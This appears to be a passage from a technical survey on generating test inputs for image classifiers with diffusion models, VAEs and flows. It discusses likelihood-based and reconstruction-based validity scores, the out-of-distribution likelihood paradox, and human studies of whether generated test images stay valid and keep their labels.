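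Searches of this kind need hundreds or thousands of trial images, and a diffusion model takes many steps to make each one. HyNeA, a tool by Weissl and colleagues, uses gradients to reduce the number of trials. It freezes the diffusion model and attaches a trainable auxiliary network, which starts as a copy of some of the diffusion model's layers. The copied layers add their output to that of the originals through connections whose weights start at zero, so the first image is the one the diffusion model would have made on its own. HyNeA runs the model under test on this image and computes a loss that combines the distance between the model's output and a chosen wrong class with the pixel distance from the first image. The gradient passes back through the model under test and every denoising step to the auxiliary network, whose weights change slightly. The cycle repeats until the model under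 test gives the wrong answer. Each test image requires its own short training run, but no written description or collection of example failures.

Weissl and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers on ten classes and compared HyNeA with GIFTbench's diffusion search and with Mimicry.

| Method | Predictions changed | Average runs of the model per test | People saw the original class | Realism (0 to 1) |
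|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 17 to 25 | 79% | 0.75 |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 282 to 700 | 46% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry | 82% to 95% | about 2,500 | 29% | 0.39 |

HyNeA's saving in time is smaller than its saving in runs because computing gradients through a diffusion model is slow. It took 64 to 98 seconds per image on average, compared with 109 to 121 for Mimicry. The human ratings come from 20 people, who judged 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry but only four from GIFTbench. Weissl and colleagues also replaced Mimicry's objectives with their own, so the Mimicry results are not for the published tool.

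On photographs of faces, HyNeA changed the predicted attribute every time, for example from eyeglasses to no eyeglasses. But Weissl and colleagues describe the tool as making the attribute itself appear or disappear, and if it removes the glasses from the picture, the new prediction is correct. They did not collect human ratings of these images, so the 100% rate is weak evidence that the model made errors.

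### Images from written requirements

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from requirements that an engineer might write for the model under test. Each has the form "if the input has these features, the model shall respond in this way". One example, from Virginia's driving code, is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car shall not accelerate. The condition provides a prompt for a generator, and the required response provides a check on the model's output, so the method needs neither a seed with a known label nor a second model for comparison.

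The method has three steps:

1. It labels the training images with the terms that occur in the requirements. For driving scenes, a program derives them from a graph of the vehicles, lanes and traffic lights. For faces, a model that answers questions about images supplies the labels.
2. For each requirement, it selects the training images that meet the condition and uses them to fine-tune Flux, a text-to-image diffusion model with 12 billion parameters. The fine-tuning leaves Flux's own weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones.
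3. It generates new images from the text of the condition, runs the model under test on them and checks each output against the required response.

Mozumder and colleagues wrote 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving. Automatic classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated images met their condition. The models under test violated 17 of the 19 requirements at least once in 10 rounds of 1,000 images each.

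Some of these violations were spurious. The researchers inspected 30 failing images for each requirement that the model failed more than 10% of the time, and report false positive rates below 11.5%. But these rates are shares of all generated images, including those the model passed. For the rule that the car shall accelerate at a green light with no vehicle close ahead, the rate was 11.3%, but all 30 inspected failures showed a vehicle close ahead, so the model was right not to accelerate. After the researchers removed similar scenes from the fine-tuning data, only one image in 1,000 failed, and it did not meet the rule's condition either. One of the 17 violated requirements therefore appears to have produced no real failure.

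Other failures exposed a fault in the requirement. The driving model very often failed to slow down when a red or yellow light controlled its lane, but in the failing images that Mozumder and colleagues inspected, the light was far down the road. They suggest adding a distance to the requirement.

### The objection that generators stay close to their data

The earlier example of a generator trained only on daytime street images is one case of a broader objection, which has three premises:

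1. A generator favours what its training data contain.
2. Those data lack the same things as the training data of the model under test.
3. The failures most worth finding occur on inputs that the data lack.

If all three are true, the search covers everything except the region that matters, and a long run without failures is false reassurance.

The first premise has good support. Kang and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of Sinvad, that a VAE will rarely produce faces of an ethnicity that is rare in its training data. Their VAEs also tended to make unusual inputs more typical when reconstructing them. Those with codes of only one or two numbers rebuilt an oddly written 7 as a 3, a 9 or a 4, although larger codes reduced such errors. RBT4DNN aims to generate images that resemble the training data, and Mozumder and colleagues count it as a success that the mix of features in their generated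 images closely matches the mix in the training images.

A search can compensate for examples that are rare in the generator's training data, but not for examples that are missing from it. If one street photograph in 10,000 shows snow, a faithful generator will draw snow about once in 10,000 images, and a search can find those images more often than random sampling would. If no photograph shows snow, the generator has not learned how to draw it.

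The second premise holds for CIT4DNN and Sinvad, which use VAEs trained on the same data sets as the models under test. It holds less well for generators that began as general-purpose image models, such as Flux.

The third premise is too strong as a general claim. When Mozumder and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on generated insects, the classifiers labelled some insects on flowers as daisies. Such scenes are common, and the error is arguably worth knowing about. Kang and colleagues even prefer inputs close to the data, because they want to find failures that could happen in use. This is reasonable for a system whose surroundings will stay as they were when engineers collected the data, so the objection is strongest where conditions may change.

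A rare code does not necessarily produce a rare scene, so searching among rare codes may not reach the edge of the data, though CIT4DNN's higher fault rates partly support the idea that it does. If one training image in 10,000 shows snow and the codes fit the Gaussian well, snow scenes occupy a region that holds about one code in 10,000. CIT4DNN's rarest band holds about the same share of codes, but it need not be the same region, and the snow scenes may all have codes of ordinary length. Covering combinations of three coordinates improves the chance of reaching them but may not be enough to single them out.

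Another reply is to use a generator trained on far broader data than the model under test, but the evidence for this is mixed. Mozumder and colleagues compared Flux with and without fine-tuning, using a statistical distance between the generated images and the matching training images. Fine-tuning on automatically labelled images reduced the distance by only 1.3% on average for faces, which Flux had probably seen in large numbers, but by 75% for digits and driving scenes. Unlike the real driving images, those generated without fine-tuning showed some cars driving in the opposite direction to the car with the camera, and the camera's vertical perspective shifted. Broad training therefore helped most with subjects that the broad data covered well. However, the distance increases with any departure from the training images, including novelty a tester might want, and fine-tuning pulls the generator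 back towards the data whose gaps are the problem. If the model under test also learned from much of the web, a web-trained generator may share its gaps.

Recombination seems the most promising reply. A generator trained on thick strokes and on 3s might produce a very thick 3 even if its training data contain none. Dola and colleagues sorted digits by orientation, brightness and stroke complexity, and found that ordinary and rare codes together covered more combinations of these features than DeepHyperion-CS, an older tool that varies such features directly. Mozumder and colleagues chose pairs of features that occur together in less than 1% of the digit and face images. But their method needs some examples of each pair for fine-tuning, and Dola and colleagues did not report which of their combinations were missing from the training data. Neither group withheld a combination from the training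 data to test whether the generator could still produce it. This would be easy to test with digits. One could remove every very thick 3, keep the other 3s and the other thick digits, retrain the generator, and have people count the very thick 3s that a search finds.

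## Learned scores of plausibility: likelihood, reconstruction error and energy-based models

Photographs have no counterpart to the Boltzmann weight, and a tester who generates thousands of images cannot inspect each one. Testers usually rely instead on a plausibility score that a separate network learns from the training data. They either compute the score for every generated image and discard those that score badly, or build it into the search.

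### Likelihood and the house numbers

Likelihood is the most obvious score of this kind. The tester fits a density model to the training images, chooses a threshold and rejects every image whose density falls below it. Normalising flows are convenient here because they give the density exactly. A flow is a generator G that also runs backwards, so every image x has exactly one code z, with as many numbers as the image has pixel values. The density is

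log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det J(z)|,

where p(z) is the Gaussian density of the code and J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of G at z. The determinant measures how much G expands the volume around z, and expansion thins the density.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the density of photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection. They report results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model assigned a typical house number about 10^994 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Of these inputs, a uniformly grey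 image had the highest likelihood, at 0.589, and random noise had the lowest, at 15.773. A threshold that rejects low-likelihood images would therefore reject typical CIFAR-10 photographs before the grey image.

Models trained on pictures of clothes likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothes. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with a VAE and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Averaging five flows made almost no difference. The effect runs in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as expected.

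Better generators have not removed the problem. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, repeated the comparison with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. When a random CIFAR-10 photograph was paired with a random house number, the photograph had the higher likelihood only about 6% of the time. This is a paradox because a model trained on CIFAR-10 generates pictures resembling CIFAR-10 and never produces house numbers, despite their higher likelihood.

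### Why simple images get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues point to variance. House-number images have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, with pixel variances 11% to 21% lower. Suppose a model is simply a Gaussian with variance σ² for each of the 3,072 values. Images with the same mean and variance s² then have an average log density of

−(3072/2) × (ln 2πσ² + s²/σ²),

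which rises as s² falls. At s² = 0.8σ², it exceeds the average for the model's own samples by about 307, a factor of e^307 in density. For flows that expand volume equally everywhere, Nalisnick and colleagues derived a rough approximation in which the less varied collection wins whatever the network's weights are. Making images greyer did raise their likelihood.

A broader version of this explanation is based on image complexity. An ideal compression program would store x in −log₂ p(x) bits, so a density model is in effect a compressor. Smooth images compress well. According to Kamkari and colleagues, earlier work had shown that flows depend heavily on correlations between neighbouring pixels. Images of house numbers have those correlations too, which would explain why a flow gives them high density without having been trained on them.

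Another explanation compares a uniformly grey image to the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian, where the density is highest but practically no draw lands. This suggests testing for typicality instead of high likelihood. The entropy H is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, and a typicality test accepts an image only if

|log p(x) + H| ≤ ε.

A test that accepts only images with near-average likelihood would reject house numbers, because their likelihood is too high. But many strange images also have an average likelihood. Gradually blending random noise into a grey square takes it from 0.589 bits per dimension to 15.773. It must pass the average of 3.464 along the way, and at that point the test would accept a grey square with some static on it.

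Some researchers blame poor model fit. If no photograph could belong to both datasets, a house number has zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, and a model that assigns it any other density is wrong. But Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on images of clothes gave lower likelihoods to its own generated images than to handwritten digits. The flow is by definition a perfect model of its own output, so poor fit can't be the whole explanation.

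Their own explanation is geometric. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, so a thin enough region can have an enormous density and still hold almost no probability. They illustrate this with two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The main cloud is a disc, with width σ in two directions and a tiny thickness ε in the third. The other is a needle, with length σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two, and holds only a small share δ of the probability. A Gaussian's peak density is proportional to its share of the probability divided by the product of its widths, so the needle's peak exceeds the disc's by a factor of about δσ/ε. With σ = 1, δ = 1/10,000 and ε = 1/1,000,000, the factor is 100. Ranking points by density would therefore place the needle's centre above every point of the disc, even though only one draw in 10,000 comes from the needle.

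Simple images resemble the needle because they vary in fewer independent ways. Each additional dimension they lack multiplies the factor by σ/ε, so the model can give them a very high density but a total probability so small that, in practice, it never generates one. The effect is one-sided because, if the unfamiliar images varied in more ways than the training images, a high density would give them a large total probability, and the model would generate them.

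These accounts are partly compatible. Complexity helps explain which unfamiliar images get high densities, and low dimension explains how a model can give those images high densities without generating them.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density model cannot determine which inputs are abnormal. They start from the fact that density depends on the coordinates. Suppose x is uniform on the interval (0, 1). Every point has density 1, so density doesn't mark any of them as unusual. If we record y = x² instead, the chance that y is below t is the chance that x is below √t, which is √t. Differentiating gives the density 1/(2√y), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9, so points near 0 now rank highest. If we record w = √x, the density is 2w, and the same points rank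 lowest. Although y and w carry the same information about x, a rule that rejects the least dense 5% rejects every x above 0.95 when applied to y and every x below 0.05 when applied to w.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any positive score one might assign to the inputs, some continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns the density into that score. The change needs to alter only one coordinate. Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates. In coordinates that make the distribution uniform on a unit cube, the log density at every point and the entropy are both 0, so every point is perfectly typical.

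Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem applies to ordinary pixel values as well as to contrived coordinates, because pixel values result from sensor design, image processing and downsampling, none of which was chosen to make density a good measure of abnormality. They construct an image of mostly near-black pixels with a few white ones. The near-black pixels are far more common but are spread over a proportionally wider range of colour values, so both kinds have the same density. A perfect density model then scores a particular dark grey as abnormal but not the white pixels, which a person would notice first.

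Density in pixel coordinates may still work, but the argument shows that it is not guaranteed to, so a tester who uses density has to justify the choice of coordinates. Physical energy largely avoids this problem, because an arrangement of atoms has the same energy in any coordinates.

Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of such assumptions, since even the slightest Gaussian noise in either dataset makes its density positive everywhere. If the datasets overlap in this way, even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could assign higher density to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, so this ranking would not necessarily be a sign of misfit.

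### Reconstruction error

Other scores use the error an autoencoder makes when it rebuilds an image. Training makes this error small on images like the training data, and ideally it is larger on others. But a uniformly grey square can get a low error because it is easy to rebuild, and a legible but oddly written 7 can get a high error if the autoencoder turns it into a 9, as the smallest VAE that Kang, Feldt and Yoo tested did.

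Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this error in SelfOracle, a tool that warns when a self-driving car's camera shows something unfamiliar. SelfOracle scores a frame x with reconstruction x′ by averaging (x_i − x′_i)² over all pixel values. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on ordinary driving, then uses the curve to find the threshold that gives the user's chosen rate of false alarms. In one example, the fitted curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the mean error is 0.038, and a false alarm rate of 1% of ordinary frames gives a threshold of about 0.065. While driving, SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that a single odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

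Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle on three driving networks in a simulator, adding rain, snow, fog and darkness that the networks had not seen in training. It predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. For one driving network, a VAE with the threshold set for 5% false alarms caught 149 of 196 dangerous periods but also raised 304 alarms that were not followed by a crash. A convolutional autoencoder at the same setting caught only 6 of the 196. A car can drive safely through unfamiliar conditions, so many of the 304 alarms may have correctly detected unfamiliar weather. For judging generated images, such alarms matter less than the difference in performance between autoencoders.

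*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) presents a similar validator, called DAIV in later work, designed for generated tests. It uses a VAE whose decoder outputs a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i for each pixel. DAIV encodes the image, draws a code from the resulting Gaussian, decodes it and computes the density of the original image under those means and deviations. This "reconstruction probability" penalizes errors less at pixels where the decoder is uncertain (large σ_i), whereas SelfOracle weights errors at all pixels equally.

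Dola and colleagues set DAIV's threshold using examples of invalid inputs, with pictures of clothes for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images for house numbers. They chose the threshold with the best F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the first case, DAIV wrongly rejected 0.3% of real digits and wrongly accepted 1.42% of clothes. For house numbers, the two error rates were 2.4% and 6.19%. They chose the digit and house-number data sets partly because models trained on them do not show the likelihood paradox.

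SelfOracle's threshold controls how many ordinary images the tool rejects, but the number of bad images it accepts remains unknown. DAIV's threshold accounts for both errors, but only for one kind of bad image. A test generator needs to separate legible digits from damaged ones, and a threshold that separates digits from shirts may not be the right one for that.

### Filtering the output of three test generators

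Dola and colleagues used DAIV to check three tools that generate tests without any model of the training data. DeepXplore looks for inputs on which networks disagree. DLFuzz makes small changes to a seed to alter the prediction and raise neuron coverage. DeepConcolic adapts a software-testing method for finding inputs that reach a chosen part of a program. They ran the tools on four digit classifiers and four house-number classifiers, and DAIV's VAE rejected 42% of the tests on average.

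The VAE's rejection rate varied widely. It rejected every input DeepConcolic generated. For DeepXplore on digits, it rejected over 90% of the images with one covered rectangle but under 1% of those with small blacked-out patches, perhaps because most of a digit image is already black. It rejected 94% of the lightened images for one classifier and under 1% for another.

Rejected tests often raised neuron coverage more than accepted ones. On the smallest digit classifier, DeepXplore's accepted tests activated 38.5% of the neurons and its rejected tests 55.8%. Across all classifiers, tools and four coverage measures, Dola and colleagues report that rejected tests covered at least as much as accepted ones in 72% of comparisons. That figure is inflated because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests. Without them, the share is nearly 60%. This is still a problem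 for using coverage as a goal, because a tester can raise coverage with images that may be worthless as tests.

It is less certain that the rejected images were bad. Dola and colleagues call an image invalid if it appears to lie outside the training distribution, but such an image may still be possible to label. They repeated the check with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and set its threshold in the same way. On the digit data it had the same F-measure as the VAE, 0.99. Yet it rejected every digit image from DLFuzz, whereas the VAE had rejected 36% to 46% for three classifiers and under 1% for the fourth. This large disagreement was not apparent from the calibration on clothes. DLFuzz keeps its images close to real ones, so PixelCNN++ probably rejected them because of faint pixel noise that does not affect legibility.

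### Energies that exist only through training

An energy-based model is a network that converts an image x into a single number E(x) and defines the density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z,

where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all images. Nobody can compute Z for a large network, but training can do without it. Each step lowers the energy of some training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. The sampler usually starts from noise or an earlier sample and moves the image downhill in energy, with a little random noise at every step. The energy therefore ends up low near the data and high where the sampler has been. Anywhere else, it depends on how the network extrapolates.

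The formula is the Boltzmann weight with kT set to 1, but a learned energy has no physical scale. Doubling every energy and the temperature leaves the density unchanged, and no measurement fixes either one, so a tester cannot set a threshold by comparing an energy difference with kT. A tester also cannot check a learned energy against an independent calculation, which is possible for molecules. When a network gives a low energy to a meaningless image, the tester must rely on another network or a person to catch the error.

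Some detectors compute an energy, −ln Σ exp(z_k), from an ordinary classifier's class scores z_k. Adding the same amount to every score lowers the energy by that amount but leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine the energy. Using this energy in testing has another drawback, because the outputs of the model under test then affect which of its failures count.

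Yoon and colleagues designed a more promising version, the normalised autoencoder, which uses the reconstruction error as the energy. Training lowers the error on real images, as usual, but also raises it on images sampled from the model. This corrects a flaw of ordinary autoencoders, which reconstruct some unfamiliar images well, at least for the images the sampler finds. Kamkari and colleagues note that the method sacrifices the quality of generated images to do this.

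### Attempts to repair the likelihood

A density ratio divides p(x) by the density of x under a second, background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh stress that the tester must still choose the background, which amounts to guessing what abnormal inputs look like. Plain likelihood involves the same kind of guess, because it is the ratio to a uniform background. Ren and colleagues train the background model on distorted data, hoping that the ratio will cancel whatever the two models share. Serrà and colleagues instead correct the likelihood for how much an ordinary image compressor shrinks the file.

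Gradient-based scores use the slope of the log density, on the idea that a narrow spike in density has steep sides. Kamkari and colleagues combine likelihood with an estimate of dimension. For a flow, they count the independent directions in which a small change to the code noticeably changes the image. They reject an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. Another test adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original.

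Kamkari and colleagues compared these scores on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means a score is almost always wrong. Each column heading lists the training images first, then the unfamiliar ones.

| Score | Clothes, digits | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | House numbers, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
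| Flow: slope | 0.516 | 0.722 | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Flow: compression correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Flow: likelihood and dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 0.240 | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion: reconstruction | 0.970 | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.984 |
| Diffusion: likelihood and dimension | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |
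| Normalised autoencoder | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.948 |

Plain likelihood already works in the last column. The compression correction makes the results worse, and the likelihood ratio reverses the ranking. Researchers had mostly tested such corrections on the pairs that cause the paradox, but a correction for simple images penalises those images even when they are the familiar ones.

The comparison is biased towards the combination of likelihood and dimension, which looks strong throughout. Its figure uses the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and one possible pair ignores dimension, so the combination can never do worse than likelihood alone. In practice, a tester has to fix both thresholds without seeing the unfamiliar images. The normalised autoencoder is the only score here that stays above 0.85 on all four dataset pairs, and it is clearly the best at telling faces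 from CIFAR-10 photographs.

Several recent methods also use more than one number. *DUO* (2026) takes two readouts from a diffusion model. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes the earlier corrections for reducing a generative model to one or a few numbers. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes probabilities exactly, and keeps the likelihood at every node. Because it judges batches of inputs, it could show that a generator's output as a whole departs from the data, but not which images a tester should discard.

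Other recent papers still work on the likelihood itself. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses entropy to address the problem, and *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses densities from latent diffusion models. Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that a latent space is another choice of coordinates. It may be a better choice than pixels, but a tester would have to show that for their task.

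### What a search does to a score

All the figures in the table come from images that nobody selected to fool the score. A search selects its images, which changes how often the score is wrong, even if the score is used only to filter the results at the end. Suppose a search finds 1,000 illegible images and five legible ones that the model under test gets wrong, and the filter accepts 1.42% of illegible images, which is DAIV's rate for clothes. About 14 illegible images pass, so they make up nearly three quarters of the reported failures even if all five legible ones also pass.

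When the score is part of the search objective, the search also moves towards inputs that the score wrongly rates as plausible. Under Glow, turning a typical CIFAR-10 photograph uniform grey raises its log likelihood by about 8,800 bits, while raising the probability of a wrong class from one in a million to 0.9 adds only about 20 bits of log probability. Unless the objective gives likelihood a very small weight, the search will mostly wash out the picture. A fixed threshold removes the reward for raising the score further, but the search can still use any change that the score fails to penalise. With a typicality test, for example, it could wash out an object and add just enough noise to bring the likelihood back to average.

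Dola and colleagues built such a search by adding the VAE's score, times a weight λ, to DeepXplore's objective. It produced more than five times as many accepted tests for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers, and the average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. They describe the method as generating only valid inputs, but this is true by construction, because the same VAE is used to guide the search and to filter its results. They used PixelCNN++ to recheck the three existing tools but report no such check of the new search, where it would have been more informative. Still, the new search starts from real images and takes at most 30 steps, so it has less room to exploit the VAE than a long search from noise would.

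Longer searches are likely to exploit errors in a learned score. Nguyen and colleagues gave their digit classifier an extra class for fooling images. This class was in effect a learned validator, and their search still defeated it after repeated retraining. Falsely low energies could likewise mislead the molecular search of Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues, but they could correct these energies with a reliable calculation.

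Sampling is less prone to this problem than maximisation. Maximisation seeks the highest point of the score, however narrow the peak, whereas a sampler such as Bayes-TrEx visits regions in proportion to their probability. It will therefore rarely enter a thin region like the needle, even if the density there is very high. Sampling can still fail where the score is wrong over a large volume.

A tester can also keep one validator out of the search and use it only to check the results. This works best if the validator's design and training data differ from those of the score used in the search, because networks trained on the same images share some errors. An image that passes both checks may still be impossible for a person to label, so someone has to inspect a sample of the accepted images.

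## Validity judged by people and by rules

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one that a human expert can label confidently. Ordinary software can check the validity of its own inputs. For example, a square-root function can reject a negative number. But a neural network accepts any array of numbers of the right shape, so someone has to decide which inputs make sense.

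### What the definition lets in and keeps out

When an input is valid, testers can say that a network's answer to it is wrong, but they can't tell from validity alone whether the error will ever occur in use. For example, a classifier that calls a green-furred dog a cat is wrong, but a camera is unlikely to take that picture.

In specialised tasks, whether an input seems valid can depend on the viewer's expertise. A radiologist may see a hairline fracture in a scan that looks like grey smudges, and therefore invalid, to other people. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, faced this problem with photographs of power equipment that the company SmartInside AI had altered to show rain, fog or snow. Trained labellers could tell when an altered picture looked distorted, but not whether a cracked insulator still looked cracked, so the company's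 experts had to check every picture that the labellers passed.

Viewing time also affects whether people recognise an image. Ghobari and colleagues also used a public set of altered photographs that an earlier team had asked people to sort into cars and other things. That team gave people at most 200 milliseconds to view each image. With a few seconds, people might have recognised some of the images that failed.

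The word "confidently" rules out a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Real handwriting contains such digits, so some real inputs count as invalid.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella used the definition to compare five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of a real image. Sinvad changes the code that a generative model decodes, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generative model's first layers. DeepJanus edits a drawing of the digit. The classifier under test had given every image in the study a label other than the expected one.

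Each generator made 100 handwritten digits, 100 house numbers and 20 ImageNet pictures, except DeepJanus, which had no ImageNet version. The expected label was 5 for every digit and house number, and pizza for every ImageNet picture. Two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, judged each image by how well a VAE could reconstruct it.

Riccio and Tonella also recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site, and two of them looked at each image. For digits, each person chose one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit". For ImageNet, each person chose between pizza, the classifier's answer, another real-world object and no real-world object. The researchers dropped an image if the two people disagreed about whether it was valid. In the table, "valid to people" is the share of the remaining images that people judged valid, and "kept label" is the share of those valid images that kept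 their label.

| Data set | Generator | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | Assessors agreed | Valid to people | Kept label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 93% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST digits | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST digits | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST digits | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 54% |
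| MNIST digits | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 93% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 68% | 77% | 79% |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 73% | 96% | 50% |
| House numbers | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 74% | 90% | 9% |
| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 75% | 81% | 46% |
| House numbers | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 76% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
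| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over the three data sets, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but people had found most of the images valid. A rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them 88% of the time on the same average. The validators' rejections were the weak point. Counting only images on which the assessors agreed, the two validators made 392 rejections between them, and people had found the image valid in 323 of those cases. (These counts come from a second table in the study, which has SelfOracle accepting all of DLFuzz's digits instead of 85%.)

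The validators made both kinds of error on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. Each validator accepted 35% of them, while people found 81% valid. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, which DeepXplore often turns slightly grey. People ignore the grey, but the validators' VAEs were trained without any grey backgrounds. People rejected 18 of the digits, all of which both validators accepted. DeepXplore's lightening had turned some digits almost completely white or black, and a VAE may reconstruct such plain images easily.

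On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image. Their VAEs had learned so many textures from varied photographs that they could reconstruct almost any image, including Sinvad's patchworks of unrelated parts. The assessors agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20 images and found six of those valid. Six out of ten is compatible with a true share of valid images anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so this case shows that the validators can accept invalid images but not how often they do.

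Dropping the disputed images also inflates the generators' validity rates. If two people disagree about whether a picture shows a house number, it hardly meets a definition that requires a confident label. Counting disputed images as invalid would lower Sinvad's share of valid images from 90% to 67% for house numbers and from 60% to 30% for ImageNet.

### Valid images that changed their label

A valid image may no longer match the label of its seed. The assessors agreed that 67 of Sinvad's 100 house numbers were valid, but only six of those still looked like a 5. One of the others looked like a 1. A classifier that called it a 1 was right, but Sinvad recorded a failure because the seed was labelled 5. Most of the failures Sinvad recorded on house numbers were therefore probably correct answers.

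The search encourages label changes because it rewards any change that alters the classifier's answer, and turning a 5 into a different digit reliably does that when the classifier is good. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not keep the generative model's activations within the range seen in training. That fits the results on house numbers, where 46% of the valid images from Feature Perturbations kept their label, but the two tools did about equally badly on handwritten digits.

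On house numbers, each of the five tools produced 100 changed predictions, so they would look equally good if testers counted only those. About 41 of the images from DeepXplore were valid and kept their label, compared with 35 from DLFuzz, 28 from Feature Perturbations, six from Sinvad and four from DeepJanus.

Label preservation also depends on the class. Maryam and colleagues used human assessors to compare VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, partly because automatic validators don't check label preservation. With the smaller of their two step sizes, 65 of the 70 valid pizzas from the diffusion model kept their label, but only 39 of the 79 valid teddy bears did. Riccio and Tonella's ImageNet figures all come from pizzas, so they may be too favourable.

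Even if few altered images stop matching their labels, those images can make up a large share of the reported failures, as can the few illegible images that pass a filter. Testers should therefore check the failures separately, as *DILLEMA* (2025) does for a tool that alters existing images with language and diffusion models. In a random sample of 300 images, people found one that no longer matched its label. In a separate check of 100 images that the classifier had got wrong, they could still label most correctly. For street scenes, they confirmed that the pedestrians were still in the altered image in 11 of 13 cases. The sample is small, but the result is worrying for a test of a driving system.

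### Validity by construction

Instead of filtering images afterwards, a generator can work on a description that leaves little room for nonsense. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced DeepJanus on this principle. For a handwritten digit, it works as follows:

1. A tracing program converts the pixels into a vector drawing made of Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and control points that bend it.
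2. DeepJanus moves one of these points slightly.
3. A drawing program turns the altered curves back into an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and the classifier labels it.

DeepJanus keeps the strokes of each digit smooth and cannot add pixel noise. It searches for pairs of similar drawings, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong, and favours pairs unlike those already found. Of the valid handwritten digits it made for the later study, 93% kept their label, compared with 58% for Sinvad.

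To test a self-driving car, DeepJanus moves the points that define the centre line of a road. It discards any road that crosses itself, goes outside a fixed square or ends where it starts. The network then drives the car along the road in a simulator, and fails if the car leaves its lane. Nobody has to label anything, because the lane's position is available from the simulator.

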